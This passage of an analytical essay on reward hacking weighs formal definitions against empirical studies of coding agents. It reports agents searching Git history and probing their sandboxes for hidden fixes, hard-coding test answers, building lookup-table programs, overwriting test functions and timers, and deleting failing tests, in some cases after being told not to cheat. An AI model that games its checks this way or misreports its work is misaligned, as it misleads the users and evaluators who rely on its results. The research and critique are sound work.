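Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity. The mildest was looking for commits made after the starting point. The next was reading Git's internal storage to recover commits that no branch or tag points to. The most serious was searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

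Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui gives no overall rate, but the published results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks show at least one suspect pattern in 43 of the 80 combinations of model and task. Each combination covers three runs, so this is not the share of runs in which a model cheated. The 43 also include one case where the only pattern was a search of installed packages, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering because the task was about the build system. Such a search, on the same task, was also the only kind of pattern that Claude Opus 4.8 showed.

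On one FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. When the download failed, it checked that the network was blocked and then looked for later commits on the disk. It found none, so it designed a fix from the code it had.

None of the agents in this study recovered a fix, so the results show that agents tend to look for answers, not that they obtain correct patches by cheating. A failed search may leave the final submission unchanged, and then neither the proxy nor the true return changes. Gui still calls the search reward hacking. If correctness is the true reward, neither formal definition distinguishes such an agent from one that started analysing the code straight away.

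### Putting honesty and method into the true reward

A defender of the framework can reply that correctness was never the true reward. The formal definitions allow the true reward to be any function of states and actions, so it can also cover whether the agent is honest about its failures, how it reached the solution and what side effects it caused. On this view, the true return stayed flat or rose only because the example defined the true reward too narrowly.

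Skalse and colleagues distinguish rewards that specify a narrow task from rewards that encode broad human values, and suggest treating the first as a proxy for the second. "Solve the problem correctly" would then be a proxy too, and the flat result would come from comparing one proxy with another. This supports the defender's diagnosis, but it also makes the reply demanding. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that a narrow task reward and a broad one will always form a hackable pair, which suggests that reward functions must encode broad values or risk being hacked. They think encoding such values may be intractable, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions.

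The reply works well for special-casing. A user who relies on a fake converter will get wrong answers later, while a user who sees an honest failure knows there is still work to do. The penalty for a false claim can reflect this difference as long as the user would rather have the honest failure, so nobody has to decide first that special-casing is a hack. If the agent solves the same 40 problems as before and hard-codes the rest, any penalty above zero makes the true return fall.

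The size of the penalty matters in other cases, as it did for the agent that learned to solve 20 more problems. Evaluators of real models also have to decide how to score cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and it says the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Both calculations use the same runs and differ only in the value assigned to cheating.

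Copied fixes are harder for the defender, because a copied patch can be identical to one the agent worked out itself. The true reward therefore has to penalize the act of copying, and the penalty has to be surprisingly large. In the example, the agent solves 40 problems and copies fixes for 60. With a penalty of c for each copied fix, its true return is 0.40 + 0.60 × (1 − c). A penalty of 1 cancels the value of every copied fix and leaves the true return at 0.40, the same as the base policy's. Ludwig and colleagues in effect threatened this penalty in one version of their prompt, which told agents that a solution based on outside help would be "DISCARDED regardless of its correctness". Even then, moving from the base policy to the copying one would not be hacking under either definition. To count as hacking, c must be greater than 1, which means the true reward must rank a copied fix below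 an unfixed bug.

This ranking could make sense for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can repair bugs by itself, and who would be misled by a copied fix but not by an honest failure. It would make little sense for most people who just want their software to work. In one of the runs Jain describes, Cursor's own model found the commit with the fix and applied it using Git's "cherry-pick" command, which programmers routinely use to apply an existing commit. Jain accepts that some evaluations are meant to test how well agents use the context around a codebase, and that broad access can be part of the task there. The right penalty for the same act can therefore be large or zero, depending on who set the task and why.

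### Who decides which acts to charge for?

Researchers disagree about what counts as cheating. The command `git log --all` lists the commits on every branch, which may include ones made after the task's starting point. Gui treats it as ordinary engineering practice, but Ludwig and colleagues gave it to their judges as an example of cheating. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule for agents whose relevant commands cannot be disabled. Under this rule, an otherwise successful run fails if the agent used `git log` or `git show` at all, even to look at older commits.

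They also disagree about whether a model is cheating when it reproduces the official fix from its training data. Gui counts this as honest work because the model had the knowledge before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues count it as cheating if the model writes code from what it remembers, but not if it only mentions the remembered code in its reasoning.

Suppose an agent runs `git log --all` and then submits a correct patch. If the true reward is 1 for a correct patch, minus 1 for cheating, the run's true return is 1 under Gui's rules and 0 under those of Ludwig and colleagues, which count the command as cheating. The definition of reward hacking can't settle which is right, because it takes the true reward as given. Someone must first decide whether the command was a hack and set the true reward accordingly.

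A clear instruction can settle some of these disputes, though whoever writes it must first decide what counts as cheating. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt that forbade copying solutions from the web or from elsewhere in the Git history. The instruction reduced copying but did not eliminate it, and they argue that it made penalising the remaining cases fair. When Ludwig and colleagues gave agents a longer list of forbidden acts, the share of runs with an attempted shortcut on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 58.7–91.0 per cent to 9.4–14.2 per cent.

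No list is likely to be complete, either. A score alone is not enough on *GSO*, a benchmark that asks agents to make software run faster. Its researchers send patches that pass the correctness and speed tests to a language model, which checks them against written criteria for hacks such as tampering with the environment, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. Adams and colleagues use similar judges and acknowledge that these catch only "the forms of reward hacks we know about". They also found a borderline case that their rule doesn't clearly cover. An agent writing a graphics program found a small, well-known program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues say this can't simply be dismissed as cheating, because relating a new problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill.

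Laidlaw and colleagues raise the same difficulty about constrained reinforcement learning, in which designers add explicit limits on what an agent may do. They say that it "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward function to choosing the constraints and their weights. Adding penalties to the true reward has much the same problem, because someone must choose which acts to penalize and by how much. We can then use the formal definitions to determine whether an agent's gains outweigh its cheating, but an act that nobody thought to penalize will not lower the true return.

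## Can held-out tests stand in for the true reward?

Researchers often measure reward hacking by splitting the tests into two sets, so they don't have to list every forbidden act. The agent can see and run the visible tests, and its pass rate on them is the proxy reward. The researchers hide the held-out tests from the agent, run them on the finished program, and treat that pass rate as the true reward.

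In the Roman-numeral task, someone could hold out a random sample of the 3,989 numerals that don't appear in the ten visible tests. The general solution would pass every held-out test. The special-cased function would pass none, so its score would drop from 100 per cent to 0, and people could see that something was wrong without reading the code. However, the honest failure's score would also drop, from 60 per cent to about 51 per cent, only because a slightly larger share of the visible tests than of the held-out ones involve no subtraction.

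### The gap in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For an SQL database, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query.

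The gap for a program c is

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c),

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues write that this "directly instantiates" the framework of Skalse and colleagues, with s_val as the proxy and s_test as the true objective. They take a positive gap to mean reward hacking and a gap of zero to mean that there was none.

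Δ matches the formal definitions only loosely, because Skalse and colleagues compare two policies, whereas Δ is the gap between a single program's visible and held-out scores. Suppose an agent revises its program, and the visible score rises from 50 to 100 per cent while the held-out score rises from 40 to 65. The gap has grown from 10 points to 35, but the revision isn't a hack under either formal definition, because the true reward went up. A program that doesn't work at all can have a gap of zero, and Zhao and colleagues report such programs on their C compiler task.

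In their experiments, agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores also grew with the size of the system. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, however (R² = 0.21). Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had larger gaps. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

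The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a table. The resulting 2,900-line "compiler" looked up its input in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out tests. The agent was working inside AIDE, a search program that generates many candidates and favours those that score well on the visible tests, and it selected the lookup table.

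This run fits the formal definitions much better than the gap does. If we treat each program as a policy, switching from the real compiler to the table raises the proxy from 53 to 97 per cent and lowers the true reward from 43 per cent to 0, which is the reversal Skalse and colleagues require. If the real compiler is the base policy, the table also falls below Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. But we can see this only because the record of the run includes the earlier compiler. The table's 97-point gap doesn't show what the agent would otherwise have submitted.

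### Weak agents and dishonest agents

Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table are rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. On the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for joining and grouping, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that a join had added. One such program passed all the visible tests and 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues concede that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking", but the program's 65-point gap still counts as reward hacking on their measure.

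An honest agent of limited ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent always gets single features right, and any two features work together with probability 0.95, independently of the other pairs. A held-out test that combines four features involves six pairs, so the program passes with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The visible score is 100 per cent, so the gap is 26 points, although the agent never tried to game anything. A weaker agent with a probability of 0.90 per pair has a gap of 47 points. If a larger system's tests combine five features, and therefore ten pairs, the stronger agent's gap grows to 40 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that honest mistakes alone could make gaps larger for weaker models and bigger systems.

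Zhao and colleagues defend their reading by arguing that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification already requires every combination that the tests cover, and it includes a warning to the agent that people will use the features together. The reference solution passes both sets of tests, so the task is possible.

This is a good defence of the held-out tests as a measure of the true reward. A program that fails them doesn't do what the user asked for, and the agent had fair notice. A program that fully meets the specification has no gap, so a program with a gap must fall short somewhere. But the defence doesn't establish why it falls short. The agent may have stopped trying to do more than pass the visible tests, or it may have been unable to do better.

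One experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests the same. An agent that could combine the features but had no reason to should then improve. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. They suggest that the combinations in those tasks are difficult to implement, which makes the gap look more like a lack of ability than gaming. Even the SQL result is weak evidence, because that task has only 11 held-out tests and a fall of 26 points is about three tests.

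Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler from outside their benchmark, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The compiler's developer had relied on the GCC torture suite, a large collection of programs for checking that valid code runs correctly. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between the two pass rates reward hacking, but an oversight by the people who chose the tests explains it just as well.

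This case also shows that whether a test is held out depends on what the developer has already used. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which the compiler passes in full. If it passed those 150 tests here too, it passed only about 66 per cent of the other 149. The gap on tests that were new to its developer would then be about 31 points, not 14.5.

### Gains that don't carry over

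An earlier, smaller study by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), used a similar method. For 100 steps, agents edited a program, measured it and built on the versions that scored well. In 43 tasks, the program was a kernel for a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran by itself, while the researchers measured the speed of a full neural network training run that used it. In ten other tasks, from a collection of optimisation problems called ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, but the full set stayed hidden.

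The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. By this measure, agents hacked in 73.8 per cent of the kernel optimisations and 46.8 per cent of those on ALE-Bench. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The gap widened over time as optimisation increased. This is useful evidence because the model stayed the same throughout, so differences in ability between models can't explain the widening. Some of it may have happened without any change in how the agents behaved, though. If more kernels beat the visible baseline by step 100, but few of them would ever speed up a full training run, the difference in success rates would grow anyway.

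The study also counts results with a flat hidden score as hacking, which neither formal definition does. If a kernel takes up 2 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed shortens the run by 1 per cent, which measurement noise could easily hide. The result could still count as a hack even though the agent did exactly what it was asked to do. The 73.8 per cent also includes kernels that failed the full evaluation, some of which may contain ordinary bugs.

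When the agents were asked to review their own edits for signs of exploitation after each improvement in the visible score, the rate on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent, but the rate on ALE-Bench rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent. This is weak evidence about motives, but at least one of the rates probably measures something besides deliberate cheating.

### Comparing test results with human labels

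*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, checked whether held-out tests pick out the right programs. It used 154 difficult programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could read or edit. The researchers held out a random 30 per cent of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. Because the held-out tests are of the same kind as the visible ones, an honest program should do about equally well on both.

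For the three commercial coding agents in the study, a person reviewed every submission that any automatic check had flagged. The researchers spot-checked some of the rest and assumed the others were honest. They labelled hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking, and gave milder cases a separate label, "misaligned". Most of these milder cases were heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. For example, a heuristic solution might use brute force on small inputs and return a fixed value for large ones.

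The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, on the 145 problems with sound tests. It gives the number of submissions, with the published percentages in brackets.

| Label | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 (42.1%) | 2 (1.4%) | 49 (33.8%) |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (1.4%) |
| Heuristic or otherwise misaligned | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (2.1%) | 24 (16.6%) |

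Held-out tests would flag as reward hacks the six submissions that passed only the visible tests, but only one of them was. Two were honest attempts whose algorithms were too slow, so they are false positives. The other three were heuristics, and whether flagging them is an error depends on how strictly one defines hacking.

The held-out tests also missed two of the three hacks, because those submissions failed the visible tests as well. Claude had hard-coded only a few of the expected answers, and in many such cases it went on to attempt a real solution. An agent can therefore try to game its tests without raising its score.

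Each of these percentages represents one or two runs, so a single different run could change them a great deal. They are evidence that both kinds of error occur, but we can't use them to estimate how often held-out tests go wrong in general. The other two agents add few cases: across Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, nine submissions passed only the visible tests, of which two were reward hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest. Gemini's only hack passed all the tests. Gemini had edited the test script and removed a time limit, but its program was correct and also passed under the original script.

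The size of the drop in score from visible to held-out tests may be more informative than whether there is a drop. The honest programs that passed only the visible tests each failed just one held-out test, while the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench failed every held-out test. Flagging only large drops would clear most honest programs with a small mistake, but it would also miss an agent that solved most of the problem and hard-coded the rest.

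The three heuristics that passed every test are a different kind of failure. Claude's heuristics passed because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly, and held-out tests drawn at random from the same collection have the same weakness. SpecBench partly avoids this by making its held-out tests different from the visible ones, but then honest agents fail more of them too, and it becomes harder to tell why a program failed.

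### Tests that reject correct answers

Gabor and colleagues report nine of their problems separately because the tests are faulty. In some of these "ambiguous" problems, several answers are valid but the tests accept only one. In others, a test case contradicts the problem statement. The agents hard-coded answers far more often on these problems:

| Agent | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
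|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% (4 problems) |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% (3 problems) |
| Gemini CLI | 0% | 22.2% (2 problems) |

The rates are rough because there are only nine problems, but the jump is large for all three agents. One problem helps explain it. The choice of accepted answer there follows no rule, so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding answers or changing the tests.

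Held-out tests are a poor substitute for the true reward on these problems because they come from the same faulty collection as the visible tests. Suppose an agent writes a program that finds a valid answer for every input, but the program fails the visible tests because they accept only particular answers. The agent then adds a table of those answers. The visible score rises, and the program is still correct on every input. If the true reward is correctness, it has not fallen. But the program may well fail the held-out tests, and its scores would then look just like those of the special-cased Roman-numeral function.

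Something similar happened on a problem where the tests required different numbers of decimal places for different inputs. Claude's program calculated the answer, compared it with stored results, and printed the stored version if one was close. Gabor and colleagues decided that this was not reward hacking, because the program solved the problem and used the stored values only for formatting. They also say that an agent that "fixed" a faulty test so that it accepted every correct answer might be doing something desirable. In both cases, they had to use the problem statement to decide what the user wanted, because the test scores weren't enough.

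### Training with an evaluator that the model can overwrite

In the experiments so far, agents and search programs used the visible tests to choose between drafts, but the models themselves weren't trained. Some smaller experiments are closer to the formal definitions, because they use reinforcement learning on a proxy and hold out the full tests.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small versions of the language model Qwen3 on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but doesn't show the function. If the model's submission defines a function with that name, the sandbox runs the model's version. The reward is

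r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [it passes the full tests or the model's own tests],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A wrong solution with a `run_tests()` that checks nothing therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution. The researchers also run the full tests on every submission, so they know both its reward and whether it is correct.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a similar sandbox to measure how this training affects a model's real performance. They trained one copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with permission to rewrite the test function and another copy without it. Both copies then attempted new LeetCode problems with the test function locked. The copy trained with permission solved 1.2 per cent of them, and the other copy solved 15.2 per cent. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 1.9 and 6.8 per cent. When they unlocked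 the test function, the Phi-4-mini copy trained with permission hacked it in 99.9 per cent of attempts, and the other copy did so in 2.5 per cent.

This experiment matches the formal definitions more closely than the other coding experiments do. Training raises an explicit proxy reward, and separate tests measure something much closer to what the designer wanted. Switching from the second copy to the first raises the expected proxy reward in the unlocked sandbox and lowers the share of correct solutions, which is a reversal in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The natural base policy for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is the model before training, so comparing two trained models doesn't quite test that definition.

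Held-out tests aren't a perfect match for the true reward in Skalse and colleagues' definition either. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the test function unlocked and correctness with it locked, while the definition applies both rewards in the same environment. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by running the full tests on the same submissions that earned the reward.

Although their sandbox is built around a proxy and a full set of tests, Deng and colleagues don't rely on those two scores alone to identify hacking. They also count a submission as a hack if it contains a correct solution and a `run_tests()` that is weaker than the full tests, because they think this shows an intent to cheat. Such a submission earns full marks on both the proxy and correctness, so they classify it by what the model did rather than by its scores.

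These experiments also bear on whether a gap reflects weakness or gaming. Wu and Tang found that both models first rewrote the tests, but mostly failed because their solutions couldn't pass the tests they wrote. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly, had little success, and later went back to rewriting the tests, this time using print statements that cannot fail. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, the hacking returned sooner. Weakness can therefore lead to gaming as well as produce a gap that looks like gaming, so the larger gaps of weaker models in SpecBench could come from either.

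Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models access to the test function, and they don't claim that real training systems are usually set up this way. A second sandbox by Deng and colleagues essentially adds training to the Roman-numeral task, and its loophole is more ordinary. The prompt includes a few example tests, and a program that passes them earns the full reward even if it fails the held-out suite.

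In this sandbox, programs that passed only the example tests were often just wrong. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training. One program for counting the ways to colour a grid returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

Another program is harder to classify. It is supposed to find the smallest number of copy and paste steps needed to produce n letters, but it returns 0 if n is 1 and n otherwise. Returning n is correct whenever n is prime, so the program could reflect an honest but mistaken theory. Deng and colleagues count it among the harmful shortcuts, but the code and test results are the same on either reading.

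## What is the proxy when a deployed model cheats?

The proxy was easy to find in the LeetCode sandboxes because the researchers' code computed it and training increased it. The user of a deployed agent usually computes no score. Suppose a user asks a model to debug the converter in the Roman-numeral project. The model writes the version that never subtracts, sees four of the ten tests fail, and deletes those four.

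Most people would call this cheating, but it is hard to say which measure rose. The share of tests passed rises from 60 to 100 per cent if we count only the tests still in the folder, but stays at 60 per cent if we count the original ten. Nobody calculated either figure, and no training run will use them. Deleting the tests did not change the code, so it still converts about 51 per cent of all numerals correctly.

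### The argument over the deleted test

In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, the user Kei pointed out that people commonly use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for any undesired behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation is part of training (*All of Kei's Comments + Replies*). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that he knew about this usage and was complaining about it.

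Byrnes argues that in the traditional cases, some objective scores the behaviour highly. The CoastRunners boat, for example, earned a high reward by going in circles. He can't find such an objective when o3 deletes a unit test during deployment. The user's later evaluation doesn't qualify, because the user didn't want cheating. The literal request doesn't qualify either, because erasing the tests is not "debugging the code". The user might even have written "Don't cheat" in the prompt. A model that cheats anyway is doing the opposite of its specification, so Byrnes thinks "specification gaming" is also the wrong name.

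He suggests "lying and cheating" instead, or a longer phrase saying that the model has generalised from training that rewarded cheating. He regards that explanation as a hypothesis that may be false, and he worries that people who use the term "reward hacking" insinuate it without having to defend it.

Kei replied by separating the goal, which is what we want the model to do, from the proxy, which is how we literally evaluate it. The proxy is the reward signal in training and the evaluation function in a formal evaluation. Suppose Kei builds a training environment for a friend, with a score that imperfectly captures Kei's goal. The friend runs a model in it, and the model does something that scores highly but goes against the goal. Kei finds it strange that calling this specification gaming should depend on whether the friend trained on the score.

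This is a good argument against making the label depend on training, since the behaviour and the score are the same either way. But the example starts with a score that somebody built, and doesn't provide one for a user who only typed a request. Kei accepts this and says the proxy is often undefined in such cases. Kei considers one possible proxy, whether the user believes the model did what was asked, but thinks it is borderline. If that were the proxy, a model that edits tests without fooling the user wouldn't be gaming a specification.

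The proxy has to come from something other than the behaviour we are trying to explain, such as a scoring program, a training run or a criterion in the user's request. For any behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal, so if we choose a proxy afterwards to fit what the model did, such as the share of remaining tests that pass, every mistake counts as a hack of some proxy. If the user had written "make all the tests pass", deleting the failing ones would satisfy the request as worded, and Byrnes's objection would be much weaker. The objection would be as strong as before if the user had added "without changing the tests".

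### Two things that share a name

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, another LessWrong post, proposes separate names for two phenomena. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when reinforcement learning on a reward function R reinforces a strategy that scores highly under R but that the developers would have preferred not to reinforce. Task gaming happens when a model cheats or takes shortcuts on a task given in its prompt.

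Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task often occur together. For example, a model might learn to overwrite its test function because training rewards it for doing so. But a model can also exploit a misspecified reward without cheating on any task in a prompt. Language models can learn to flatter people or, more trivially, to overuse the word "genuinely", because the model that scores their answers scores these habits higher than the developers intended.

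Task gaming can also occur alone. The post cites work in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it cheat more, although no reward function had scored the cheating. It also mentions speculation that reinforcement learning with perfectly good rewards teaches models persistence, which turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

We can't diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation from behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward used in training. Task gaming is easier to observe because it is a kind of behaviour, whatever caused it. Deleting the tests would count as task gaming even if we never found out how the model was trained.

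The formal definitions describe misspecified-reward exploitation. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition explicitly applies only to a policy optimised for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues had the same situation in mind, but their two inequalities compare only expected returns, without mentioning training. Suppose a model that has never trained on the Roman-numeral task meets it in a one-off evaluation and submits the special-cased function instead of the honest failure. If the true reward is the share of numerals converted correctly, this is still a reversal under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether or not anyone ever trains on the score, which fits Kei's intuition. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't apply, because no one optimised the model for this score. Neither definition can be applied when there is no score to serve as the proxy, as with the deleted tests.

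### Cheating after an instruction not to

Byrnes's example of a model that cheats after being told not to is realistic. METR added different instructions to the prompt for one of its RE-Bench tasks, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to reward hack. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived enough for o3 to notice, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

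*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* separately tested models on adapted versions of such tasks and also found that o3 hacked the most, often despite instructions not to. Its results rely on a single language model as judge.

In these runs, unlike the deleted tests, there was a scoring program, METR's, that o3 could exploit. "Specification" could therefore mean either the program or the prompt. o3 exploited the program and disobeyed the prompt, so Kei and Byrnes can both describe the same run correctly.

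The model also seemed to know the difference, at least in the fake kernel case, where it answered no every time METR asked whether its plan matched what the user wanted. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said its actions did match, so it doesn't always recognise that it is cheating. METR contrasts the model with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played and couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong.

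More specific instructions can work better. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, the model must complete tasks described in separate text files, one of which is empty. The prompt says that a program will loosely check that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Forbidding the particular exploit, or letting the model give up on an impossible task, reduced the cheating substantially but did not stop it.

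### Training on honest answers only

METR's explanation, that o3 picked up the habit in training, is plausible, but METR did not train the model and so cannot test this explanation. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) examines whether a model could learn to hack from training in which every final answer was honest.

They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that came with test cases. One test case in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing. The experiment had three steps:

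1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that otherwise it wouldn't be rewarded. It hacked in 28 per cent of its answers.
2. They threw away the hacks. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining hacks with the help of a language-model judge, and checked the result by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples after deleting the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

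The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Another copy, trained on honest answers with the instruction left in place, hacked less than the original.

The likely explanation is that the answers were honest but the reasoning before them often showed some inclination to cheat. In one example, the problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered a workaround to pass the test, and then wrote the correct function. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified a test as incorrect. Without the original instruction, the training examples showed a model thinking about the tests unprompted.

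If we take the labels "honest" and "hack" as the proxy, then the proxy and the true reward are the same function here, and a function can't form a hackable pair with itself. The trained model did worse on the measure used to choose its training data. This is a failure of training to generalise as intended, and neither formal definition describes it. We could try to make the definitions apply by treating fine-tuning as optimisation of an implicit reward, such as one for imitating the examples, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that we could then describe every undesired result of training as a misspecified reward.

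The experiment is good evidence that perfect outcome labels aren't enough to prevent hacking, but much weaker evidence about why commercial models hack. The paper says its procedure is almost certainly not the cause there, and the experiment covered only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The same examples made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hack less. For every model, however, removing the instruction produced more hacking than leaving it in.

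Commenters asked for a version trained only on the final answers, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. The authors agreed this would be valuable. Another commenter suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. ariana_azarbal replied that it had missed two or three, which she had found and removed by hand. So few errors probably can't explain the result, especially since the multiple-choice version needed no judge.

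A bad reward doesn't always lead to hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then training models on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it. This prevented the models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, even though the training signal still reinforced special-casing.

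### How reinforcement learning affects cheating

Reinforcement learning may still contribute to cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, in which developers had trained the first model further in reasoning to produce the second. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

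The large increase in cheating on coding tasks has two proposed explanations. Training may have rewarded similar cheating, or the models may have generalised from reasoning that was harmless at the time. The first would be misspecified-reward exploitation that later shows up as task gaming, and the second would be task gaming alone. The comparison cannot distinguish between them because it covers only finished models. Some of the increase also reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat.

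*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. The researchers used the true reward only to measure hacking. Most off-the-shelf models showed no strong tendency to hack and could still benefit from training on the imperfect proxy. But when 5 per cent of the worked examples contained hacks, most models went on to develop the behaviour. The proxy was imperfect in both cases, so a definition based only on the two reward functions would miss the effect of the hacks in the worked examples.

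### Do the models want reward?

If a deployed model were trying to get reward, we might also answer Byrnes that the proxy is whatever the model believes a grader would score highly, even if there is no grader. Alex Turner (TurnTrout), who took part in the perfect-labels experiment, thinks this doesn't describe current models. In his view, they find unintended ways to appear to satisfy a task, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. He calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from choosing actions in order to get reward.

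The view goes back to his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which he quotes in the comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the model need not adopt reward as a goal. He thinks the paper's experiment supports this, because fine-tuning on honest answers also strengthened the thoughts about cheating that preceded them. He also cites, as evidence against reward-seeking, an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

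One reader objected that models like o3 do optimise for reward in a weak sense. The reader said these models seem to want to "solve the task", will try strange things that training never explicitly rewarded, and have an idea of the task that is closer to the reward than to what people intended. However, the reader doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward signal if it could. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a broader family of motives that could cover such cases, including a desire for each action to be reinforced or for the model to be deployed.

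Another reader brought up a model that was asked to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The reader thought this looked like hacking the reward itself, which would make Turner's distinction rather unnatural. Someone replied that the timer is like a camera: it supplies an input to the reward function and isn't part of it. This preserves the distinction, though they acknowledged that there are probably edge cases. There may be many in coding environments, where timers, tests and scorers are all files and programs.

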